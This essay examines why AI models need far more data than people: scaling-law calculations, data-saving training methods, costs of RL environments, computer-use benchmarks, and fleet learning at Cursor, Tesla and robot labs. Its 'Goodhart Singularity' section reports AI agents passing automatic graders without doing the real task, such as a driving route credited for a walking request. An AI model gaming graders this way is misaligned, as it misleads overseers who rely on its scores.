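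This is a good reply to Amodei, but a company may hire more experts than a model needs. Companies want high reliability on every variation of a task, and they can afford to buy more data than necessary because so many customers will use the result. Nobody has published how little expert material a current model would need to reach the level of a competent beginner.

Within a session, models look much more like people. They can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Gwern goes further, saying that in like-for-like comparisons, neural networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. He counts BabyLM as support, but its results on questions and world knowledge are hard to reconcile with that. Still, the claim is plausible for large models that have already learned a great deal. Many of the games in ARC-AGI-3 pose much the same problem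 as Dubey's, and a leading model can now work out most of them in a session. The 2018 agent, which started with no prior knowledge, needed millions of actions.

So making a skill last is the step that takes a lot of data, and how much it takes depends on whether rewordings of the same fact count as more data. Lin and colleagues reworded each fact many times for training, so the model processed many sentences about each fact, but only one had to be collected. A firm could reword its rule about pro forma invoices in the same way, but it is much less clear what a reworded example of good video editing would be.

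## Can more parameters, computation or better algorithms close the data gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, so a developer who is short of data could build a bigger model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that even a model with as many parameters (weights) as the brain has synapses (connections between neurons) would not learn as efficiently as a person. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so matching the brain would take a model 20 times larger. By the best-known scaling law, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only "by a factor of ~10".

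### How far size alone can go

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion weights that the team then built according to its findings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
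- E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data.

Training takes roughly 6·N·D calculations, so on a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve its data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which gives

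α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

A model with this balance is compute-optimal, and its size term is β/α times its data term. If N now grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can rise by the same amount without changing the loss. The smaller amount of data, D′, satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

so the saving in data is

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the exponents published in 2022, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. As Patel said, other constants do not change the result much. The exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also give about 7, and those in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*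 (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) give 8.5.

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974, where the second term depends on parameters and the third on data. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so it could match this loss with a data term of 0.157, which takes about 190 billion tokens. That is about a seventh of Chinchilla's data, but about 900 times as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has encountered.

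### Does the factor of ten settle the matter?

The factor depends on where the model starts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, but that developers deliberately train some small models on far more, because small models are cheap to run. For a model trained on k times the compute-optimal data for its size, the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + (β/α)·k^β)^(1/β)

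If k is 10, the factor is about 29. Part of this only reverses the developer's earlier choice, since a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about a quarter of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions current practice of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is 100 times the usual optimum. At that ratio, the factor is about 180 with the corrected exponents. But a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, both within Patel's estimates for the largest models, has the compute-optimal ratio. His factor of ten is about right for such a model.

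A model as large as the brain would save less data than an infinitely large one. Under the corrected law, growing a compute-optimal model from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters reduces the data needed by a factor of about 4.1. A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Closing that 15-fold difference would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 3.9. The post argues that lifespan limits how much data an animal can get, while a larger brain only needs more energy, so evolution favoured huge brains trained on little data. This may well explain why brains are large, but under the corrected law their size explains little of the data gap.

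A synapse may also correspond to more than one parameter. The post cites a study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. It also gives Byrnes's reply that much of this complexity may do nothing useful, just as physicists use 22 parameters to describe a transistor that a computer uses as a switch. The number of parameters per synapse matters little here, because even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a compute-optimal model by only a factor of seven or eight.

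Model size may matter more for cars. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 GB of memory, according to the post, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit weights, or roughly one for every 4,700 synapses in the brain. If driving followed the same law, which nobody has shown, a 29- to 180-fold reduction in data could eliminate Waymo's 70-fold excess over a teenager's waking hours, but not Tesla's 3,600-fold excess.

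The law is least reliable for very large models with very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five outliers from their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar computing budgets. An infinitely large model would be an even more extreme case, with zero tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated to larger computing budgets. Even a factor of seven may therefore be too optimistic with ordinary training.

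Another difficulty is that the law compares models at equal loss, a measure on which people do badly. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. The 18-year-old has used less data than a leading model to gain abilities that loss measures poorly, but has not matched the model's loss. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That is reasonable if it means that enlarging current models will not make them learn like people. But the law describes only one family of architectures and training recipes, so we cannot use it to estimate how hard a better curve would be to find.

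### Spending computation to save data

Kim and colleagues looked for a better scaling curve by training models on only 200 million tokens, about the amount of language a person meets by adulthood, with as much computation as the models could use. Under the usual recipe, larger models and more passes through the text eventually made the models fit the training text too closely and predict worse. The team corrected this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay. The avoidable part of the loss then fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, much faster than the Chinchilla law's 1/N^0.34. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models did better still.

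In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) built such a group with less computation. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text and trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. They then used a small set of unseen text to decide how much each copy should count in the final prediction.

Another approach is to rewrite the data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a separate model reword each document 32 times. They also tried inserting 32 explanations into each document to show how each part led to the next.

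| Method | Real text (tokens) | Weights per model | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 2.09 times |
| Ensemble of five models | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited ensemble and model size (extrapolated) | 200 million | No limit | 5.17 times |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 100 million | 1.8 billion | 12.9 times |
| 32 rewordings per document | 200 million | 300 million | 1.48 times |
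| 32 explanations per document | 200 million | 300 million | 1.80 times |

The savings are only roughly comparable because the studies used different baselines. The model that did the rewriting had also trained on far more text, so some of the savings in the last two rows may come from that text, although the researchers give reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. Ensembles also take a lot of computation to use. In q0's main test, the best one combined 128 models, all of which had to run for each prediction. Distillation can reduce this computation. In the 2025 study, a single small model kept 83% of the benefit of an ensemble of eight.

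The largest reduction in data came from adding a skill to a trained model. An ensemble of eight models, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, slightly outperformed a single model trained on 73 billion. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold reduction. But they had tuned the training settings for the ensemble, while the single model used settings from an earlier paper, so a fairer comparison might give a smaller figure.

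Patel's gap was between 50,000-fold and 500,000-fold for models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Dividing by q0's factor of 12.9 leaves a gap of about 4,000-fold to 40,000-fold. Dividing again by the factor of seven for model size would be wrong, because q0's models were already very large relative to their data.

### Do the savings last at larger scales?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis extended the Chinchilla law to cover reused data:

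L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·R)^β

R is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much each is worth compared with a fresh token. In experiments with models of 14 million to 600 million weights, η fell as R grew, so reuse could add only a limited amount. The fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition could make 200 million fresh tokens worth about 23 times as many, but 12 billion worth only about 5 times as many. For 10 trillion, the multiple is about 1.25, though this extrapolates far beyond the 30 billion fresh tokens tested. The paper also projects that paraphrasing stops helping at around 7 billion weights.

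If these projections hold, methods that work well on the amount of text a child encounters would save little in training a leading model on trillions of tokens. They might still be useful in the accounts department, where there are few examples from the one firm.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence. The method finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then generates new documents from the whole collection. It learns from the same text that the final model will use, so it doesn't bring in knowledge from a better-trained model. The method consistently beat repeating the original text when tested on a 3-billion-weight model with up to a trillion training tokens. *Continually self-improving AI*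 (2026) also reports tests with a 6-billion-weight model.

According to the LessWrong post, this improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more original text would have. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, that is equivalent to having about six times the data, since 20^0.6 ≈ 6.

The benefits of training first on data without words have proved less reliable. A neural cellular automaton is a grid in which a small random network sets the rule for how each cell changes in response to its neighbours. To predict the next grid, a language model has to infer that rule from earlier grids. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that training a model on 164 million tokens of such grids before ordinary text lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, by 5.7%.

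Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of this gain in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, but it disappeared when they changed how they set the random starting weights, because the model trained only on text improved more. When they tuned the starting weights' settings for each method and added the grids to the usual training, the grids still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. With equal total computation, models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of real text predicted new text better than models trained with any of the synthetic alternatives. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once training on text began.

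### Practising in a learned world

An agent can also reduce the real experience it needs by learning how its surroundings respond to its actions and then practising on its own predictions. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, and the learned simulator a world model.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system for the video game Minecraft, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play. According to the LessWrong post, it first learned to predict what would appear on the screen after each key press or mouse movement. It then practised inside these predictions and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions. It did much better than earlier agents that used 100 times as much data. In another test, it learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when only 100 hours of the recordings included the player's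 actions and the rest were video alone. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned from about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. It uses its world model to compare possible moves before acting, and re-examines old play as the model improves. On a scale where 1 is human level, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 against a human score of 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored 100 against about 70,000. Most of the games it played badly give few rewards and require a lot of exploration. People can handle these games better because they already know about things like keys, doors and ladders. The agent learned impressively fast given that it started with no such knowledge.

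These successes came in small worlds that an agent can learn to predict. The post points out that language models get most of their reinforcement learning from real attempts and have no separate world model to practise in. A commenter replied that running a real program often takes less computation than imagining its output, and is more accurate. That is true of code, but the accounts department cannot let a model practise by sending a supplier a thousand wrong payments. The model would need a simulator of suppliers and supervisors, and nobody has demonstrated a world model that is both general and detailed enough.

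### Is an undiscovered algorithm missing?

The LessWrong post concludes that most of the apparent gap disappears on closer inspection. It attributes the most extreme ratios to unfair comparisons between educated people and untrained networks, and some of the rest of the gap to the brain's size. The post argues that world models, replay, synthetic data and better reward functions can close most of what remains. On this view, researchers already know roughly which ingredients they need and have to combine and scale them, which usually takes more computation for each real example.

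The post also gives reasons to doubt that the brain has a much better way of adjusting its connections. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could more plausibly use than backpropagation, but on current evidence none works better in the largest AI models. Gwern agrees, and adds that the human brain looks more and more like an enlarged primate brain, with no known major change in design. He suggests training enormous models on small, diverse datasets with unusually large weight updates, in the hope that they will generalise like people, though he calls the idea speculative. Kim and colleagues' strongly regularised models are a small step in this direction, and their results support the idea only modestly.

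Byrnes replied in the comments that he agrees language models lack model-based learning, but thinks the brain uses a form of it that nobody has discovered yet. He says the theory that the brain is an enormous language model "hangs together", but thinks it is wrong. His reasons include the brain's continual learning, the structure of the cortex, which looks nothing like the layers of a transformer, and his view that the brain does not learn by true imitation. His argument about learning to drive has not been refuted either. The post's author agrees that a model would need a few new algorithmic ideas to learn driving as a person does, but doesn't expect them to look very different from today's algorithms.

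Byrnes also argues that imagined practice should count when comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and played the other 39,999,900 in its head, Byrnes would still count all 40 million, because the algorithm needed that much practice to play well. A person who plays chess in their head or replays a memory pays little attention to the outside world, so the replay takes time away from new experience and does not add to the total. By this measure, EfficientZero V2's two hours leave out all its simulated and repeated play, and q0's 100 million tokens leave out the 960 passes.

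One commenter suggested that people unconsciously run many simulations, much faster than real events. Byrnes did not find this plausible but gave no detailed answer. Eight hours of replay at normal speed during sleep would add only 50% to the experience from 16 waking hours, so the brain would have to replay events hundreds of times faster to approach the amount of practice these programs get.

Byrnes's way of counting is reasonable for comparing the brain's algorithm with a computer's. For a firm that receives ten pro forma invoices a year, the number of real examples matters more. A model that could learn from those ten and a million imagined ones would meet the firm's needs if the imagined invoices were realistic and the firm could afford the computation.

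The dispute therefore matters more for the likely cost of AGI than for whether AI can be trained on less data. Byrnes guesses that, with the right algorithm, training human-level AI from scratch could take as little as "one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics chip). The post's estimate is at least a thousand times as much computation. If the post is right, companies can narrow the gap gradually by spending more on computing. If Byrnes is right, that spending may do little to narrow the gap until someone finds the algorithm, after which learning could improve very quickly. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer the post also discusses, also thinks something fundamental is missing, but concludes that AGI is not close because nobody knows how to supply it.

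## Can jobs be learned in advance, one training environment at a time?

AI companies can automate work without first closing the data gap. They can train a model on common tasks before release, using as much data as this takes, and spread the cost over everyone who uses the model.

For each kind of task, a company builds environments that copy the software and files a worker would use and include a program that checks the result. It also hires experts to write examples and marking criteria. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write template market research. The model learns from the experts' examples first, because reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. It then practises the tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable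 rewards (RLVR).

### When does an expensive lesson pay?

The cost of one skill might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 300 experts, each working 100 hours at $100 an hour | $3,000,000 |
| 100 environments, each taking one engineer a week at $6,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 million attempts of 20,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens | $400,000 |
| Total | $4,000,000 |

These figures are assumptions, except for the engineer's week. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) takes that figure from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Each environment corrects a single failure that engineers have observed in a leading model.

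If training the model costs $4,000,000 and teaching the skill to one person costs $2,000, training the model is cheaper once more than 2,000 people need the skill. If a million people need it, training the model costs $4 per person. Even a model that was 100 times less efficient would cost only $400 per person.

The answer changes for a skill that only one firm needs. Teaching ten clerks the habits of the firm's suppliers costs $20,000, while training the model costs $4 million. Even if the clerks earn $500,000 a year between them and this skill is all the model lacks to replace them, the firm would need eight years of saved wages to recover the $4 million, not counting the cost of running the model. The suppliers would probably change their habits before then.

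### Checkable is not enough

In his June 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel argued that this kind of training also requires tasks that a model can repeat in bulk, which he calls "grindable". A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and have them try to add the same missing feature. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

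Patel used this to explain why models had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software through its screens and menus) than at coding and mathematics. An online order is easy to check but hard to repeat. Developers can build clones of Amazon, Gmail or Slack, but he said this still took a lot of human labour. He also suggested other causes, including a shortage of good image and video data in pretraining.

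XLANG Lab had similar trouble with OSWorld, its test of computer use. Google Search and shopping sites blocked agents as bots, and several institutions reported about 300 problems with the test, even though it had gone through four rounds of checks. The lab and its collaborators built their own versions of 31 websites for a harder successor, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

### Was progress on computer use slow?

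Claude models improved from 14.9% on the original OSWorld benchmark in 2024 to 72.5% in early 2026, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the version listed in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). This progress was fast, but the test was a poor measure of computer use. Epoch AI found that about 15% of its tasks required only typed commands, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better coding.

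The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are much longer, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim, for example, an agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and respond to a new message that arrives partway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task in full, but it gets partial credit for each one it passes, according to Epoch AI.

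| Model | Reported by | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists both results for Opus 5 at maximum effort without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks scores, warns that an August release of the test changed some tasks and their grading, and that Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. A comparison on the August release, reported by the software company Vellum, shows steadier progress, with Fable 5 completing 36.1% of tasks in full, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%.

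The partial scores make agents look closer to finishing than they are. The higher result for Opus 5 includes full credit for the 44.3% of tasks it completed. On the rest, its average credit was

(77.7 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3) ≈ 60%

A partly completed expense claim is of little use to an accounts department, so scores that give partial credit need caution. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports newer scores of 89.3% for that model and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but these also give partial credit, and they cover only part of a later version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1.

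Agents are already fast, and reliability is the bigger problem. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra often works through forms and spreadsheets at "superhuman speed", and Steel.dev lists it at roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in a simulation. But according to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents forget instructions, miss messages that arrive while they work and guess when they should ask the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

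Patel's description of progress as slow therefore went out of date quickly, though the best full-completion score in the table is still below 50%. His explanation has held up better. He expected computer use to improve a lot once models could build accurate clones themselves, and said computer use might soon be solved.

### Work that happens only once

Many jobs have no such clone. Patel's examples include building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay events with one decision changed to see what made the difference.

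A lawyer can't test two opening statements on the same jury in the same case. In an election, the opponent reacts to every move, and there is only one result. Suppose a campaign tactic raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take nearly 1,600 campaigns with the tactic and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An accurate simulator could run them all in an afternoon, but real elections are too few and too different from one another to build one from.

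A business has more frequent results, such as monthly sales, but its market changes as it grows. Later customers may want different things from early ones, and the founder can't rerun the first year at a different price.

Parts of all this work are easier to practise. A model can search past judgments for precedents a thousand times, and a campaign can test two fundraising emails on thousands of people in a day. Patel also sets a very high standard by asking for a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson or at building a space company as Elon Musk. If AGI means AI that can do paid work, it only has to match competent lawyers and managers. But they too learn from a few cases whose lessons are unclear, and models trained with current methods do this badly.

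### Less than one bit per 10,000 tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little information a model gets from each attempt at a long task. He starts with pretraining. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from 100,000 takes log₂(100,000), or about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. Later in training, when the model can partly predict the next token, Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits.

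In reinforcement learning on a task with a pass-or-fail result, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result contains

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. For a model that already succeeds 99% of the time, it is only 0.08 bits, which makes it expensive to turn a good model into a very reliable one. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so Ord took 10,000 as a round figure:

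1 bit / 10,000 tokens = 0.0001 bits per token

That is 30,000 times less than 3 bits. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which raises the ratio to about 3 million. At 3 bits per token, the supervisor's explanation of pro forma invoices would contain 120 bits if it were 40 tokens long, compared with at most one bit from a bare "wrong" at the end of the task.

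Ord acknowledges several weaknesses. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a plan worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Finally, a grader can give partial credit, but even 27 separate pass-or-fail checkpoints would provide at most 27 bits in a million-token attempt, about 110,000 times less per token than late pretraining.

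A more serious objection is that a pretrained model may not need many bits. If it can already approach a problem in 1,000 ways, identifying the best one takes only log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. This would help explain the large gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding. Ord attributes these gains to training that teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. His estimate is therefore a better reason to doubt that this training will produce wide-ranging skills than to doubt that it will produce strong performance on the tasks a company chooses.

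### Does practice on many tasks teach a model to learn?

The companies are betting that training will become varied enough for a model to also learn to plan, recover from errors and pick up new skills within a session. Such a model would not need to practise on a particular firm's invoices, because it would work out the suppliers' habits from the files and ask the supervisor about anything odd.

Patel considers this an open question. Amodei has suggested that models may do worse with long contexts because they were trained on short ones, and this is one reason for Patel's doubt. He asks how skill would carry over from office tasks to building a company if it does not carry over even from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and Amodei was explaining a weakness of long context windows, not reporting a test of reinforcement learning.

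Ord cites older examples of poor transfer. DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another, and a program that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses. But those systems lacked the pretraining on text that gives language models much of their breadth.

Recent results are more encouraging for the companies. Leading models now work out most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 also improved on Fable 5.1 across very different kinds of work, from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics simulation and from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts. The companies would expect these gains if their bet were right, but training a model separately for each kind of work could also produce them.

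Reed thinks separate training is the likelier explanation. He argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, companies would have shown it by now, and that models instead become good at whatever they practise. OpenAI still trains some skills separately. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company trained its November model to follow professionals' slide and spreadsheet templates. A version for lawyers scored higher on legal assignments than the general model, though OpenAI may have achieved this with better instructions and tools rather than separate training.

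Performance also remains uneven across tasks. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% on a test of scientific work but 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. The two tests differ in difficulty and grading, so the gap is only weak evidence that skills do not transfer well.

A more direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of work, using the same total computation for each, and then give them all the same new kind of work. If the companies are right, the copies with the most varied training should learn it fastest.

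### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed is responding to the idea that an AI company could automate its own research and soon produce superintelligence inside a data center. His main argument is that the data needed to learn most work does not exist. The internet contains plenty of commentary on negotiating and running companies, but few records of each step people took. Coding is an exception because the code itself is the work. The argument would apply even to a model that learned as efficiently as a person, because the model would still lack relevant data to learn from.

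He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, and until they choose, a simulator has no such information to copy. An isolated company would also struggle to tell which of two continual learning methods was better, because it would have no realistic range of problems to test them on.

The name comes from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a simpler case, in which an agent asked for the shortest walking route could get credit for a driving route because the grader checked only the places along the way. An isolated lab that kept optimizing its models for such graders might see its scores rise while the models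 got no better at real work.

Reed calls his own claims bombastic, and his argument is stronger against the idea that AI could learn in complete isolation from the world than against the idea that progress will be fast. An efficient learner would need some practice in the world, but perhaps only as much as a new employee gets in a few weeks. One reader replied that companies will keep deploying models in the easier industries anyway, which will supply data for the rest. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than AGI, and much office work already leaves detailed records. Some feedback would still be slow, because even an efficient learner running an election campaign would have to wait until election day to find out whether it had worked.

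## Can many copies learn together instead of each learning alone?

Models that are already at work encounter much of what simulations leave out. In fleet learning, a developer pools their experience in a repeating loop:

1. Many copies of one model do their jobs, while software records what each copy did and how people responded.
2. The developer gathers the records and discards any that it may not use or does not trust.
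3. It trains the shared model on the rest, often mixed with older data to limit forgetting.
4. It tests the new version and, if the results are good, replaces every copy with it.

A clerk learns from far fewer cases but cannot pass the skill directly to a colleague, who still has to practise after hearing the clerk's explanation.

### When pooling pays

Suppose a skill takes a person 100 practice cases and a model 100,000, and that every worker or copy who needs the skill meets one case a day. For a fleet, the time to learn it is

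days = cases needed / (copies that meet the case × cases per copy per day)

| Learner | Cases needed | Copies that meet the case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | – | 100 days |
| Model, common skill | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| Model, skill needed at one firm | 100,000 | 5 | 55 years |
| Model as efficient as a person, one firm | 100 | 5 | 20 days |

A fleet of copies that learn together learns faster than one person once more than 1,000 copies encounter the same kind of case. The fleet can also need less practice overall than a human workforce, because 10,000 clerks who each practise 100 times go through a million cases in total.

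Pooling hardly helps with the skill that only one firm needs, because five copies learn five times as fast as one but would still take 55 years. The last row shows that better sample efficiency would solve this problem even with only five copies.

Many skills are partly the same everywhere and partly specific to one workplace. A fleet of copies could quickly learn that some suppliers send a preliminary bill, but not which of a particular firm's suppliers do so. Ten thousand invoices from 10,000 firms count as 10,000 practice cases only if the copies can learn the same thing from each one.

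### Robots with a shared model

Robot experiments measure the effect of pooling most directly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots running one shared model. People first trained the model with demonstrations and corrections, and then it learned by imitating the robots' own successful runs. When a run failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched the pooled successes for similar moments. It then trained more often on the best matches, typically ten, so a success on one robot could help correct a failure on another.

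On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. The researchers tested this on two robots that had contributed no training data. People still had to mark each run as a success or failure and reset the scene.

*SOP* (2026) compared robot fleets of different sizes. After 180 minutes of training, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. Four robots collect more experience in that time, so this does not show that pooled experience is better than the same amount from one robot. Pooled experience may still be better, because it is less tied to the quirks of one workstation.

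In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. It reached an average success rate of 95%, usually after a few hours of practice in the real world. The tasks included restocking groceries and making tea, which takes three to five minutes. But in all three studies, the researchers chose the tasks, and many robots could practise the same one. None of the studies tested a skill that only one robot would ever need.

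### Cursor's online learning

Cursor has trained its models on users' responses since at least 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) and two co-authors explain the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

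0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out bad ones.

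Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it makes whole edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that takes about five hours. Each round turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version for lost abilities before release. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and come from the company's own measurements, but they show that the loop works in a commercial product.

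Jain and the co-authors called this approach unusual because most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. In June 2026, Patel still complained that AI companies waste what their models encounter at work. He estimated that running models for users takes 30% to 50% of a company's computing power and does almost nothing to improve the models. But the companies do want some of this data. In the spoken version of his August essay, Patel says that coding products already offer new users rewards for allowing training on their sessions.

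### Cars and rare events

AIwire reported in 2023 that Tesla was collecting video from its customers' cars to train a shared driving model. A large fleet is especially good at finding rare events. Carscoops reported in 2026 that Tesla's cars were covering about 29 million miles a day with the company's driving software switched on. Suppose a hazard appears once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 830 years, while the fleet would meet it about three times a day. But if the model needed 100,000 examples, the fleet would take 94 years to collect them.

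Tesla also has to find the useful moments in its fleet's data, most of which is presumably routine. EVBase, a company blog, repeats Tesla's claim that the fleet produces 500 years of driving data every day.

Evidence of improvement is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that, in data collected from drivers, the distance between critical interventions on highways rose from 85 miles to 724 in about six months. Tesla had also released a new version of the software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fleet data. In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). The fleet passed 10 billion miles later that year, but Carscoops saw no sign that an unsupervised version was close.

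Waymo's driverless cars have covered only about a fiftieth of that distance. They carry more sensors and operate in limited areas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fleet size. Still, it is evidence against judging a company's progress by miles alone.

### Limits on learning from deployment

Customers may refuse to share their data. If contracts barred training on data from 80% of the 10,000 copies in the example, the common skill would take 50 days to learn instead of ten. That delay is tolerable, but the customers who refuse may all be of one kind. If every hospital refused, the fleet would never learn from hospital work. In his August essay, Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who allow training on their data, and may keep their best models from those who don't.

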